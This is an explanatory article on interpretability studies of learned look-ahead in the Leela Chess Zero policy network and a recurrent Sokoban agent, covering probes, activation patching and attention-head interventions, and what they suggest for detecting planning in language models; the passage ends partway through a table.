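# Look-ahead inside chess and Sokoban networks, and what it implies for detecting planning in language models

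## The two networks and what planning over outcomes means

Neural networks can now play chess and other demanding games well while choosing each move in a single pass of computation, without a separate search program. Researchers study the inside of these networks to learn how they do this. The networks may apply many rules of thumb about the current position. They may also use look-ahead, which means representing later moves and using that representation to choose the current one. Much of the work on this question concerns two networks, one inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and a much smaller one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The same question arises for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, but it is harder to pose because it is less clear what a language model would be planning.

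A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. If it has selected a rhyme before it writes the line that ends in that rhyme, it has planned some text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses as its illustration a chess position in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, delivering checkmate. A network that plays the knight move because of the mate on h4 has planned a board state, an arrangement of pieces that does not exist yet and that its present move helps to bring about.

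*Planning over outcomes* means choosing the current output using an internal representation of the states of the world that output would lead to, while *planning over text* means choosing the current word using an internal representation of words to be written later.

In a game the distinction almost disappears. Write *s* for the state of the board and *a* for an action. The rules supply a function *f* such that

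*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

and in Sokoban, which has no dice and no opponent, nothing else enters. Anyone who has the present board and a list of the coming actions can work out every later board. Chess needs the opponent's moves too, but the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players from a given position, contains them. "Knight g6, pawn takes, rook h4", set beside the starting position, fixes the final board down to the last pawn.

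Text also has a trivial transition rule, which is that each step adds one word to the end. This rule doesn't cover anything that happens outside the text. Suppose a model is drafting a tenant's letter about a broken boiler and, while writing the greeting, represents the threat of legal action that will close the letter. That representation determines how the letter ends but not whether the landlord repairs the boiler, and the model could write the whole letter without representing the landlord's response.

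Even in a game, a network could represent future moves without representing the positions they lead to. It might have learned only that a rook move to h4 tends to follow a knight sacrifice on g6, much as one stock phrase follows another. Ruling that out requires evidence of a *transition model*, a representation of how each action changes the state of the environment, or some other sign that the expected position affects the network's choice. Finding future moves inside a network is therefore weaker evidence of planning over outcomes than it first appears, though in chess and Sokoban the evidence comes close to showing such planning.

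### Sokoban and the network that learned it from reward

Sokoban is a puzzle for one player on a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves an agent one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a wrong move can make a level unsolvable (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). To push a box to the left, for example, the agent has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two adjoining sides, so the agent can never get behind it to push it out. A box against a long wall can slide along the wall but cannot leave it. If the box can no longer reach a target, the level is lost, although the game still accepts moves. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the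 hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

The Sokoban network comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, in which Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) tested whether a network built from ordinary parts, with nothing in its structure that mirrors a search tree, could learn to behave like a planner. They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC (later work writes "Deep Repeating ConvLSTM"). Most of what follows concerns a DRC that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released with *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. It has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

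The Sokoban network takes a 10 by 10 image of the board, with one pixel per square. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares to play on, with four boxes and four targets. Two convolutional layers encode the image. A convolution computes a new value for each square from that square and its near neighbours, using the same small set of weights everywhere on the board. The result passes through three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and learned gates that control what enters the memory, what stays and what comes out. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid, so each square has its own memory cells, in 32 channels per layer. The network runs the stack of three layers three times before each action, hence the name DRC(3,3), which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. At the start of each repeat, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom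 layer.

The filters in these layers cover only 3 by 3 squares, so on their own they would move information across the board one square at a time. To spread it faster, each layer also receives the average and maximum of its own previous output over the entire board. A small fully connected block turns the final grid into a probability for each of the four actions (up, down, left, right) and an estimate of the reward still to come.

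The memory carries over from one step of the game to the next, so the agent can start computing where a box should go, take a step, and then continue the computation. Guez and colleagues point out that a purely feedforward network, which starts afresh on each board, cannot do this.

Nobody showed the network a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues trained it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means that the network acts and receives rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the weights accordingly, without a built-in copy of the rules that the network could consult to try out an action in advance. The reward is −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one and +10 for finishing the level. (Guez and colleagues list a step cost of only −0.01 for their original agents.) The training method belongs to the family called actor-critic. The network's own estimate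 of future reward, *v*, serves as a baseline. If the return *g* that followed an action exceeded the baseline, training makes that action more probable in similar situations, and if it fell short, less probable. In symbols, the weights θ of the policy π move in the direction

(*g*ₜ − *v*ₜ) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is the history of what the network has seen so far and the gradient is taken with respect to θ.

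An agent that finishes a level in 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set, scores 11 points: 4 for the boxes and 10 for completion, minus 3 for the steps. An agent that wedges one box in a corner and then walks about until the 120-step limit loses 12 points in step penalties and can gain back at most 3. Yet the agent receives the +1 for a box immediately, even if that box now blocks the way to the other targets. Training also applies a discount factor of 0.97 per step, so the 10 points for completion count for about 4 when they are 30 steps away, which is still more than the 1 point for a hasty push. The reward therefore gives the agent good reason to foresee blocked positions, but it doesn't specify how to do so.

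The network trained on 900,000 levels for two billion steps of play. It then solved 99.3% of unseen ordinary levels and 76.6% of a harder set, which Guez and colleagues had built only from levels that an earlier network failed to solve.

### The chess network and its teacher

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2018 game-playing system. In competition it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied the *policy network* without the search. This network maps a single position to a probability for each possible move, so any look-ahead they found would have to take place inside one pass through it.

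Leela's policy network is still a strong player without search. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network with no search and reached ratings above 2600, far beyond most amateurs though short of the best humans. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports lower ratings for the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid games, when it played on Lichess with some deliberate randomness in its opening moves. At either level, a player has to cope with tactics that rules of thumb handle badly, so the network is a reasonable place to look for something better.

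Leela's network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, with 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. Each of the 64 squares plays the role of a token and has its own vector of 768 numbers, which the layers update one after another. The updates rely on attention, which lets each square take in information from other squares, using weights that the network computes anew for every board position. Every square can draw on every other, whereas a token in the usual language model can draw only on tokens before it. The squares have no earlier-to-later order, so if the network represents a future move, it has to do so on one or more squares of the present board.

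The way Leela scores moves suggests which squares to examine. After the last layer, the network computes two new vectors for every square: a source vector *u*, for a piece that leaves the square, and a target vector *v*, for a piece that arrives there. The score of a move from square *i* to square *j* is the product *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ. The network discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. In the running example, any information that favours the knight move must therefore reach the knight's current square or g6 by the last layer. If the mate on h4 is part of why the network favours the move, information about it must travel to one of those squares from wherever the network holds it. Only attention moves information between squares, which makes Leela convenient to study.

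Leela's input includes the pieces and, for each square, a fixed code that marks which other squares some kind of piece could reach from it in one move. Its designers therefore gave it part of the geometry of chess, whereas the DRC had to learn from experience even that a wall stops a box. Leela normally receives several past positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues lightly retrained it to work without the past positions so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. They report that this did not weaken its play.

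Leela's training differs from the DRC's in a way that matters for the interpretation of everything found inside it. The policy network learned by imitation. An earlier network, together with its tree search, played games against itself. At each position the search visited some candidate moves more often than others: it returns to moves that have led to good positions, and gives a head start to moves that the network already favoured. If *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, the training target is that move's share of all the visits,

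π(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ *N*(*b*),

with the sum over all legal moves *b*. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, training adjusts the policy *p* to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the shares. A second output of the network, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, learns from the final results of the games.

Leela's policy therefore imitates a planner. The search that produced the visit counts looked ahead explicitly and at length, but the counts record only how much it favoured each *first* move. For the puzzle with the knight, the target would contain a large number beside "knight to g6" and nothing about the rook. A network could in principle match such targets with an enormous collection of patterns, or by carrying out some condensed form of the look-ahead itself. Five years before anyone examined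 Leela's internals, Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that learns from examples to copy a planning process almost perfectly. They thought it should not, and chose to judge planning by behaviour. But behaviour cannot determine what a network represents, so one has to look at the activations, the numbers that the layers compute for a given input.

The difference in training also affects what we can learn from each network about language models. A language model first learns by imitating people's writing, so in that respect it is closer to Leela than to the DRC. But Leela's teacher chose moves only by the positions they led to, while human writers choose words for many reasons, including how the sentence sounds. The DRC's training resembles the later stage in which developers train language models with rewards, though its rewards come from a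 world of a hundred squares whose rules never change. Neither resemblance is close, and Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that he suspected internal planning in a language model might look "pretty different" from the unusually clean signs in chess.

### The chess puzzles

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions in which look-ahead was likely, since they did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Many positions contain no tactics, and a general sense of good squares is enough to choose a move. They started from 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated from human games. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, which is at least three moves long. A "move" here is one turn by one player, often called a half-move, so the 3rd move is the first player's second turn, which in the example is the rook's move to h4.

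Three filters reduced the set of puzzles. The first removed easy puzzles by discarding any in which a weak network related to Leela, with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. The second kept only puzzles in which Leela itself gave at least 50% to each of the solver's moves. If Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect the correct continuation inside it, and if it was looking ahead along a mistaken line, an experimenter would not know which line to search for. The third required the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because with two good replies available, the solver's next move would depend on which one was played, and there would be no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, one in forty. Sandmann and colleagues later obtained 23,601 using the same criteria.

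The authors set these thresholds by looking at puzzles that seemed interesting, and they say they did not tune them on the results of any later experiment. Even so, the selection limits what the results can show.

The puzzle set provides little evidence about how common look-ahead is in ordinary play. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, but that it affects the output less when simpler cues already settle the move. Testing that guess would require positions that the filter removed. The puzzles also can't show what happens when several replies are plausible, since each was chosen for having one obvious reply.

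Filtering also increases the share of puzzles that involve sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. In the running example, White puts a knight on g6 and a pawn captures it. A weak network tends to evaluate such a move as losing a piece, so these puzzles pass the first filter easily. Jenner and colleagues report that most of their effects are considerably weaker in the remaining 17%, where the two squares differ. They suggest that sacrifices may call for more look-ahead, or that the parts of the network they identified may specialise in sacrifices, but they do not choose between these explanations. I would treat an average over the full filtered set as closer to an estimate for sacrifices that work than for chess in general.

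### A plan, a plan in use, and a search

"Planning" has several meanings in this literature. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They use "decision-time planning" to mean the capacity to choose immediate actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. This is close to planning over outcomes, but it also explicitly requires evaluation. Guez and colleagues instead used three behavioural criteria: the agent should cope with new layouts, learn from modest amounts of data and improve when it has more time to compute.

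Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 found the earlier claims about the DRC too vague and proposed more precise definitions. They define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions, and call it *causally represented* if it passes two tests, which rely on standard interpretability tools. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered input, to measure how much the output depends on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero.

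Let *z*ₜ be the network's internal state now, *s*ₖ a possible state of the environment at some later time *k*, and *m* a probe. The test of prediction is that

*m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) ≈ *a*ₖ

holds with sufficient accuracy on average over later times: from what is in the network now, the probe can read what the agent will do then. The test of causality is that when an experimenter edits *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions change to match what the probe now reads. Both are necessary. A probe may extract information that is present in a network and plays no part in its decisions, in which case the plan would be legible to the experimenter and idle in the machine.

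In the formula, the experimenter supplies the later state *s*ₖ to the probe, and the definition does not require the network to represent that state itself. This hardly matters for Sokoban, because the actions determine the boards so directly. But if we apply the definition to a language model, with words as actions and the text so far as the state, a planned rhyme could satisfy it completely. A model could therefore have a causally represented plan while planning only over text. To establish planning over outcomes, one must also show that the network represents the states its output would lead to, and that those representations help determine the output.

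Taufeeque and colleagues define *search* as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network that represents the line knight g6, pawn takes, rook h4 and plays the knight move because of it has a plan. If it also represents what would follow from a quieter first move, scores both futures and chooses the better one, it has searched. It is unsettled whether either of the two networks does this.

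Jenner told Filan that his team's experiments do not distinguish between two procedures. Leela might start from a desirable later move, such as a mate, and work back to the moves that would prepare it. Or it might start from the moves available now, find good follow-ups to each, and judge each move by its follow-ups. Only the second procedure, which compares candidate moves, is a search in the sense just given. Both could be planning over outcomes, since in both Leela can put a knight where a pawn will take it because of the position after the rook reaches h4.

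## Future moves decoded from the activations

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the starting position already determines that the rook will go to h4. Leela's first layer receives the whole board, so someone with enough computing power could extract the mate from its activations, and the same would be true of a network that never looks ahead. A probe can show that the information has taken a form that is easy to read, but only if the probe is simple. If a formula with a modest number of adjustable weights finds the rook's move in a layer's activations, the network has probably done most of the computation needed to find that move by that layer.

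A probe's accuracy needs a control, because the probe may learn during its own training that follow-up moves tend to land near the opposing king, and predict them quite well without using anything the network has learned. The usual control is an identical probe trained on something that contains the position but none of the network's learned computation, such as a copy of the network with random weights or the raw input. The gap between the two scores then reflects what the network's training contributed. Even a wide gap doesn't show whether the later layers use the information.

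### The 3rd move in chess, and later ones

Jenner and colleagues took the form of their probe from Leela itself. One attention head in layer 12 often links the target square of the 1st move to the target square of the 3rd, which in the example means g6 and h4. The strength of such a link depends on the product of two compressed vectors, one from each square. The probe copies this arrangement with weights of its own:

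Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of ( *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c* ).

Here *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the squares on which the 1st and 3rd moves land, and *y* runs over all 64 squares. The vector *h*(*y*) holds the 768 activations for square *y* after the layer under study. *U* and *V* are learned matrices that each compress such a vector to 32 numbers, so the product measures how well square *y* fits the 1st move's target square. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The learned constant *c*, if it is a single number as the formula suggests, shifts all 64 scores equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

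The probe receives *t*₁, which the experimenters can read from Leela's output. Given g6, it must identify h4. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. Probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached 15%. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis and obtained 90%.

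These figures are for the square where the piece lands. A second probe of the same form takes that square and predicts the square the piece comes from, which is d4 for the rook in the example.

A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so 15% is well above chance. The random network presumably still passes on enough information about the pieces for the probe to learn some regularities of chess puzzles. The probe alone is unlikely to account for the remaining 77 points, but it might still be working out the move from facts that the trained network represents about the present board. A trained chess network surely represents many such facts that a random one lacks, such as which squares around the black king are undefended and which lines are open to the rook. *U* and *V* have about 49,000 weights between them, and they might combine these facts into a good guess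 at h4 even if Leela never does. A stricter control would train the same kind of probe to predict the follow-up in a line that Leela is unlikely to consider. If accuracy stayed high there, the probe would be combining the facts itself.

The 92% accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles. The filters left only puzzles that Leela solves and that have an obvious reply, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such high accuracy possible in principle. In these puzzles, the best 3rd move is always the one Leela would choose, so the result does not establish which of the two the activations contain. Testing that would require puzzles that Leela fails, where the two moves can differ.

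Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same method to longer solutions. In one group of seven-move puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square and each later move lands on a new one. On these puzzles, the probe was less accurate for the player's 5th move than for the 3rd, and for the 7th it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

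That conclusion may be too pessimistic about Leela, because the seven-move puzzles were filtered less strictly. Only about 2,200 were available, so Cruz allowed the weak network to give the 1st move up to 20% probability and dropped the condition that the opponent's first reply be obvious. Leela still had to give at least 50% probability to the 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves, but it did not have to find the 5th or 7th. In some of these puzzles, Leela may represent a different continuation from the principal variation, and the probe would then be scored as wrong. The low score for the 7th move therefore depends on both how far Leela looks ahead and how often it agrees with the principal variation at that distance.

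Cruz also decoded the opponent's moves. In the seven-move group, the opponent's first reply lands on the square the player's piece has just moved to, so predicting it is trivial for a probe that already has the 1st move's target. A group of five-move puzzles in which all five moves land on different squares is a better test. On these puzzles, the probes predicted both players' moves with high accuracy, generally best at layer 13. But the random network scored notably higher on the 1st and 2nd moves than on later ones, so the 2nd-move result is less impressive than its accuracy alone suggests.

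The opponent's 4th move was harder to decode than the player's own 5th, even though the 4th comes sooner. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly. The difference could also arise because the filters ensure that the 2nd move is close to forced but place no such condition on the 4th, and the player's 5th move can be the same whichever of two replies the opponent picks.

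These results matter for planning over outcomes because the opponent's reply changes the board without being the player's own action. If the probes had found only the player's own moves, Leela might represent a list of intended moves without representing the positions between them. The decoded replies make that less likely, but they don't show that Leela has a transition model. Black's capture on g6 could be in the activations simply because captures there are common.

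Accuracy also falls sharply at the last layer. Cruz attributes this to the network computing its final output, which requires the next move but no longer the moves after it.

### Arrows on the Sokoban board

The DRC's memory has its own cells for every square of the board, so the experimenters could probe each square separately. One probe predicts whether a box will leave the square again and, if so, in which direction, so its output is up, down, left, right or never. A second probe makes a similar prediction about the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues predict the direction in which the agent will next leave the square, while Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, predict the direction in which it will next arrive.

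The labels for the Sokoban probes come from the agent's own play. After an episode ends, the experimenters label every square, at every step, with what happened there next. If a box leaves a square to the left at step 12, the label for that square is "left" up to that point. Afterwards, the label describes the next box to leave, if there is one. The Sokoban probes therefore predict what the agent will do, good or bad, whereas the chess probes predict the best line.

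Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps of play, an eighth as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used. Their smallest probe receives only the 32 memory values that one layer holds for one square. It chooses among five possible answers using 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. A larger version also receives the values for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

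The control probes took the raw observation as input, which describes the contents of each square with seven numbers. From one square, a probe can learn that nothing ever leaves a wall, but it has almost no basis for choosing between left and right. The control improved a good deal when it also received the surrounding squares, since a box with walls on its left and right, for example, can only move up or down. The probes on the network's memory hardly improved with the larger patch, and they far outperformed the control at either size. The network apparently stores its prediction for a square at that square, with the surroundings already taken into account. Performance was similar in all three layers.

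This control somewhat favors the network, because the memory at one square has received information from across the board through the convolutions, whereas the raw patch covers only three squares by three. An untrained DRC would also mix in information from other squares, so comparing with one would separate the effect of training from the effect of that mixing.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because nothing will ever leave most squares again. A probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time and quite useless. Both teams therefore report F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the true cases that it finds:

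F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Bush and colleagues compute this for each of the five answers and take the average, so "never" counts for no more than "left".

The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly joined up into routes from boxes to particular targets, though some routes had faults, such as a missing arrow. The small probe handles each square without access to the neighbouring ones, so it could not have made the arrows agree from one square to the next. That agreement must come from the network. The chess probe predicts only a single square, so its results can't be checked in this way.

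Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes more input, with 192 values for each square (two sets of 32 from each of the three layers). They took their data from hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. They pooled all the answers before computing F1, so their scores are not directly comparable to those of Bush and colleagues.

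Taufeeque and colleagues report that the box probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen, which is far enough ahead to cover the whole of an ordinary level. This figure measures only the share of real moves that the probe finds. F1 also penalises predictions of moves that never happen, which may be why the F1 score is lower.

It is unclear why boxes are easier to predict than the agent, but one likely reason is that the agent can often reach the far side of a box by several equally short routes, and its choice doesn't affect the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the sequence of box movements contains most of the information needed to solve a level, and they treat it as the plan. Box movements are also the part of the plan closest to a representation of outcomes, since they describe what will happen to the board. The arrows don't show the order of events,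 such as which of four boxes moves first. Separate probes for order did less well, with an F1 of 74.2% for the next box the agent will move and 54.3% for the next target it will fill.

The same team probed two other networks that play Sokoban. The probe on a smaller DRC, with one layer run once per step, reached an F1 of 72.3% for boxes and was noticeably worse at predicting distant moves. The probe on a feedforward network with no memory reached 84.5% and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. These tests used levels of medium difficulty, so the comparison with the main network is rough. The feedforward network solved only about 60% of the levels from which its probe data came. A high probe score means that a network's later moves are easy to read from its present activations, even if those moves push a box into a corner and fail to solve the level.

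### Features that predict the plan without being part of it

Not every probe succeeded, which counts against the worry that a probe can extract whatever an experimenter looks for. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. A probe for detecting when it does this reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always giving the same answer. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network probably does not represent whether it is walking in a circle.

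They trained another probe to recover the network's estimate of future reward from the activations over the entire board, and it explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer. They suspect that it was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on. Every step reduces the reward by the same amount, so the number of remaining steps almost determines the remaining reward. The probe therefore predicts the estimate well, but possibly from information that the network doesn't use to compute it.

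The same objection applies to the probes for future moves. Suppose one memory channel is active when a box will leave a square to the left, and another when the agent will stand to the right of that box. The agent has to stand there to push the box, so the two channels are nearly always active together. Training optimizes a probe only for prediction, so the probe may give weight to both channels even if only one affects what the agent does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the 2025 analysis of the Sokoban network's weights, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan, as distinct from the path channels that carry it.

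The 2024 results already contained hints of this. Single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as probes that combined all the channels. And although the probe for the agent's directions had an F1 of 72.3%, it was not very effective for steering the agent.

A probe that detects only a correlate of the plan can still forecast the agent's moves, as long as the correlate and the plan keep occurring together. In an unfamiliar level they might not, and the forecast would then fail without warning. To show that the plan drives the agent's moves, an experimenter has to intervene on the plan.

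## Interventions on represented future moves

An intervention that tests whether Leela uses the rook's later move has to remove the information about that move and leave the rest of the computation working. Damaging the activations that represent the move and checking whether Leela still favours the knight move to g6 would be a crude test, because most kinds of damage make a network play worse. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from the activations often spoiled Leela's play, but that arbitrary other changes had similarly big effects.

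### Activation patching on the knight sacrifice

Activation patching intervenes on the network using activations from a second, almost identical board. Jenner and colleagues call the original puzzle the clean board and the second one the corrupted board. In the running example, the two differ only on h6. On the corrupted board, the knight move to g6 no longer wins, presumably because the rook's check from h4 runs up the h-file through h6.

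The experiment takes three runs of the network. Leela first processes the clean board, which gives the ordinary probability of the knight move. It then processes the altered board, and the experimenters store the activations. Finally, it processes the clean board again, but the experimenters overwrite the 768 numbers for one square in one layer, such as h4 in layer 10, with the stored ones. The remaining layers continue from a mixture in which 63 squares describe the clean board and one describes the altered board. If the probability of the knight move drops, the later layers depended on something in the original numbers. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle requires 960 such measurements.

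Patching detects only information that differs between the two boards. If Leela represents the same fact about h4 on both, the swap changes nothing, however much the later layers rely on that fact. The choice of altered board therefore determines what the experiment can find. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the boards on which Leela gave the original move less than 10% probability. They then dropped any board that lowered the log-odds of that move by more than 0.2 in the weak network they had used to help select the puzzles. If the weak network gave the move 5% on the original board, for example, it had to give it at least about 4.1% on the altered one. They also dropped boards that clearly improved the player's position, since Leela might abandon the original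 move there only because it could now capture a queen. They chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

The altered board thus removes a reason to play the knight move, one that affects Leela but hardly affects the weak network. That reason may be the mate two moves later, or a more elaborate rule of thumb that the much smaller weak network lacks the capacity to represent. The selection makes look-ahead easier to detect if it is present, but doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

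The measure of damage is the log-odds reduction. If *p* is the probability of the correct move, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. A fall of 1.88 takes the log-odds to −1.88, and converting back gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13.

Reducing a move's log-odds by 1.88 would lower its probability from 50% to 13%, from 90% to 58%, or from 99% to 94%. Log-odds suit Leela because it uses a softmax to turn move scores into probabilities. Lowering one move's score by 1.88, with all other scores unchanged, therefore lowers that move's log-odds by exactly 1.88, whatever its starting probability.

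Jenner and colleagues found an average reduction of 1.88 over their puzzles when they patched the target square of the 3rd move at layer 10. The most important square changes as the computation proceeds. In the early layers it is the altered square, h6 in the example, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers it is g6, because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from that square. Both follow from how the network is built. In the middle layers it is h4, which the architecture does not favor over other squares.

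For comparison, the experimenters took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged those values, which gave 0.55 at layer 10. This comparison favors the other squares because it picks the worst of the 61 after the fact, whereas the principal variation fixes h4 in advance. Jenner told Filan he therefore thought it unlikely that h4 and its counterparts matter only as generally important squares.

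The effect varies a good deal around the average. Jenner said that some puzzles show essentially no effect, even in the filtered set. He and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and could explain many away, but he conceded that these explanations might not convince readers.

Like probing, patching does not show whether h4 holds the rook's move itself or only facts about the current board. Tracing where the information goes from h4 can help narrow this down.

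### Attention backward and forward in time

Each attention head in Leela has a 64 by 64 table of weights, one for each pair of squares. Leela has 15 layers of 24 heads, so its 360 heads have about 1.5 million weights for any one board. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Their probe copies this head's structure. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, from h4 to g6 in the example.

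They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which h4 matters most around layers 10 and 11 and g6 matters most after layer 12.

Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", meaning time in the game. The head carries information from the square of the later rook move to the square of the earlier knight move. The network itself runs only forward, layer by layer, on a board where neither move has happened.

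In most puzzles, though, removing this weight had an effect of less than 1.5. Leela may have other routes for the same information, or may depend on it less. The result also depends on puzzles with sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than zeroing this one. L12H12 may perform a different and less important function in those puzzles, since patching the whole head also had much less effect in them.

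Information also seems to flow forward in time, from the future move to its consequences. In some heads, the attention weights follow the way a piece moves. A "knight head", for example, connects each square mainly with the squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns, the team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the network. They hypothesized that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece would do on a square it has not reached yet. A rook on h4 would act along the h-file and the fourth rank, and the rook heads connect h4 with those squares whether or not a rook stands there.

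To test this, they cut every connection that carries information out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. They left intact only the connection to the square the piece comes from (d4 in the example), so that the move itself could still affect Leela's output. They used only puzzles in which the best line continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there are still consequences to work out. This excludes the running example, which ends in mate on h4. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5.

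The 60% figure does not show that these heads are more important than L12H12, because this intervention removes connections from more than twenty heads throughout the network, while the L12H12 intervention removes a single weight. In one control, cutting connections from a random square had little effect, so the amount of damage cannot explain the result. In another, cutting the connections of the 3rd move's square in the heads for the wrong pieces also had little effect. Leela therefore depends on the combination of the square and the movement of the piece that will later stand there, rather than equally on all connections from that square.

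Of all the chess interventions, this one comes closest to evidence of planning over outcomes, because the lines of a rook on h4 belong to a position that does not exist yet. It still isn't proof, because piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions as well, as Jenner and colleagues note. A rook head might encode that the h-file is open, and the network could use that information in a general preference for open files near the enemy king, without representing any particular rook move.

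### The opponent's reply

The interventions show no comparable effect for the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues found no sign that the 2nd move's target square is especially important. In sacrifices, this square is the same as the 1st move's target, which could hide an effect, but they also found no effect in puzzles where the two squares differ. Cruz extended the search to longer lines and found no group of puzzles in which a distinct 2nd or 4th move had a significant direct effect, although probes can decode those moves.

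Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because they selected puzzles with obvious replies. The reply is probably just as obvious on the altered board, so the patch would replace one representation of "pawn takes on g6" with another much like it. Leela could then rely heavily on the reply even if the patch had no visible effect.

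The second explanation is that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. If Leela no longer represented the pawn capturing the knight on g6, the knight would seem safe there, so the first move's log-odds would not be expected to fall. Cruz adds that Leela may use the replies indirectly, through several components, which patching one square at a time would miss.

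A better test would use positions where the opponent has two plausible replies and each calls for a different 3rd move. An experimenter could alter the board so that the other reply becomes best, patch only the activations for the reply, and check whether the represented 3rd move changes to match. Without such a result, the causal evidence covers only the player's own moves. This leaves a gap in the case for planning over outcomes, because the rook's mate depends on Black having taken the knight. The same gap will matter for a language model whose results depend on how a person responds.

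### Shared squares, checkmates and second lines

The difference between sacrifices and other puzzles led Cruz to sort positions into sets by which moves land on the same square. Each set's label numbers the squares in order of first use. In the running example, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the position belongs to set 112.

| Set | Where the three moves land | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Heads with the clearest effect |
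|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | First two on one square, 3rd on another | Largest | L12H12 |
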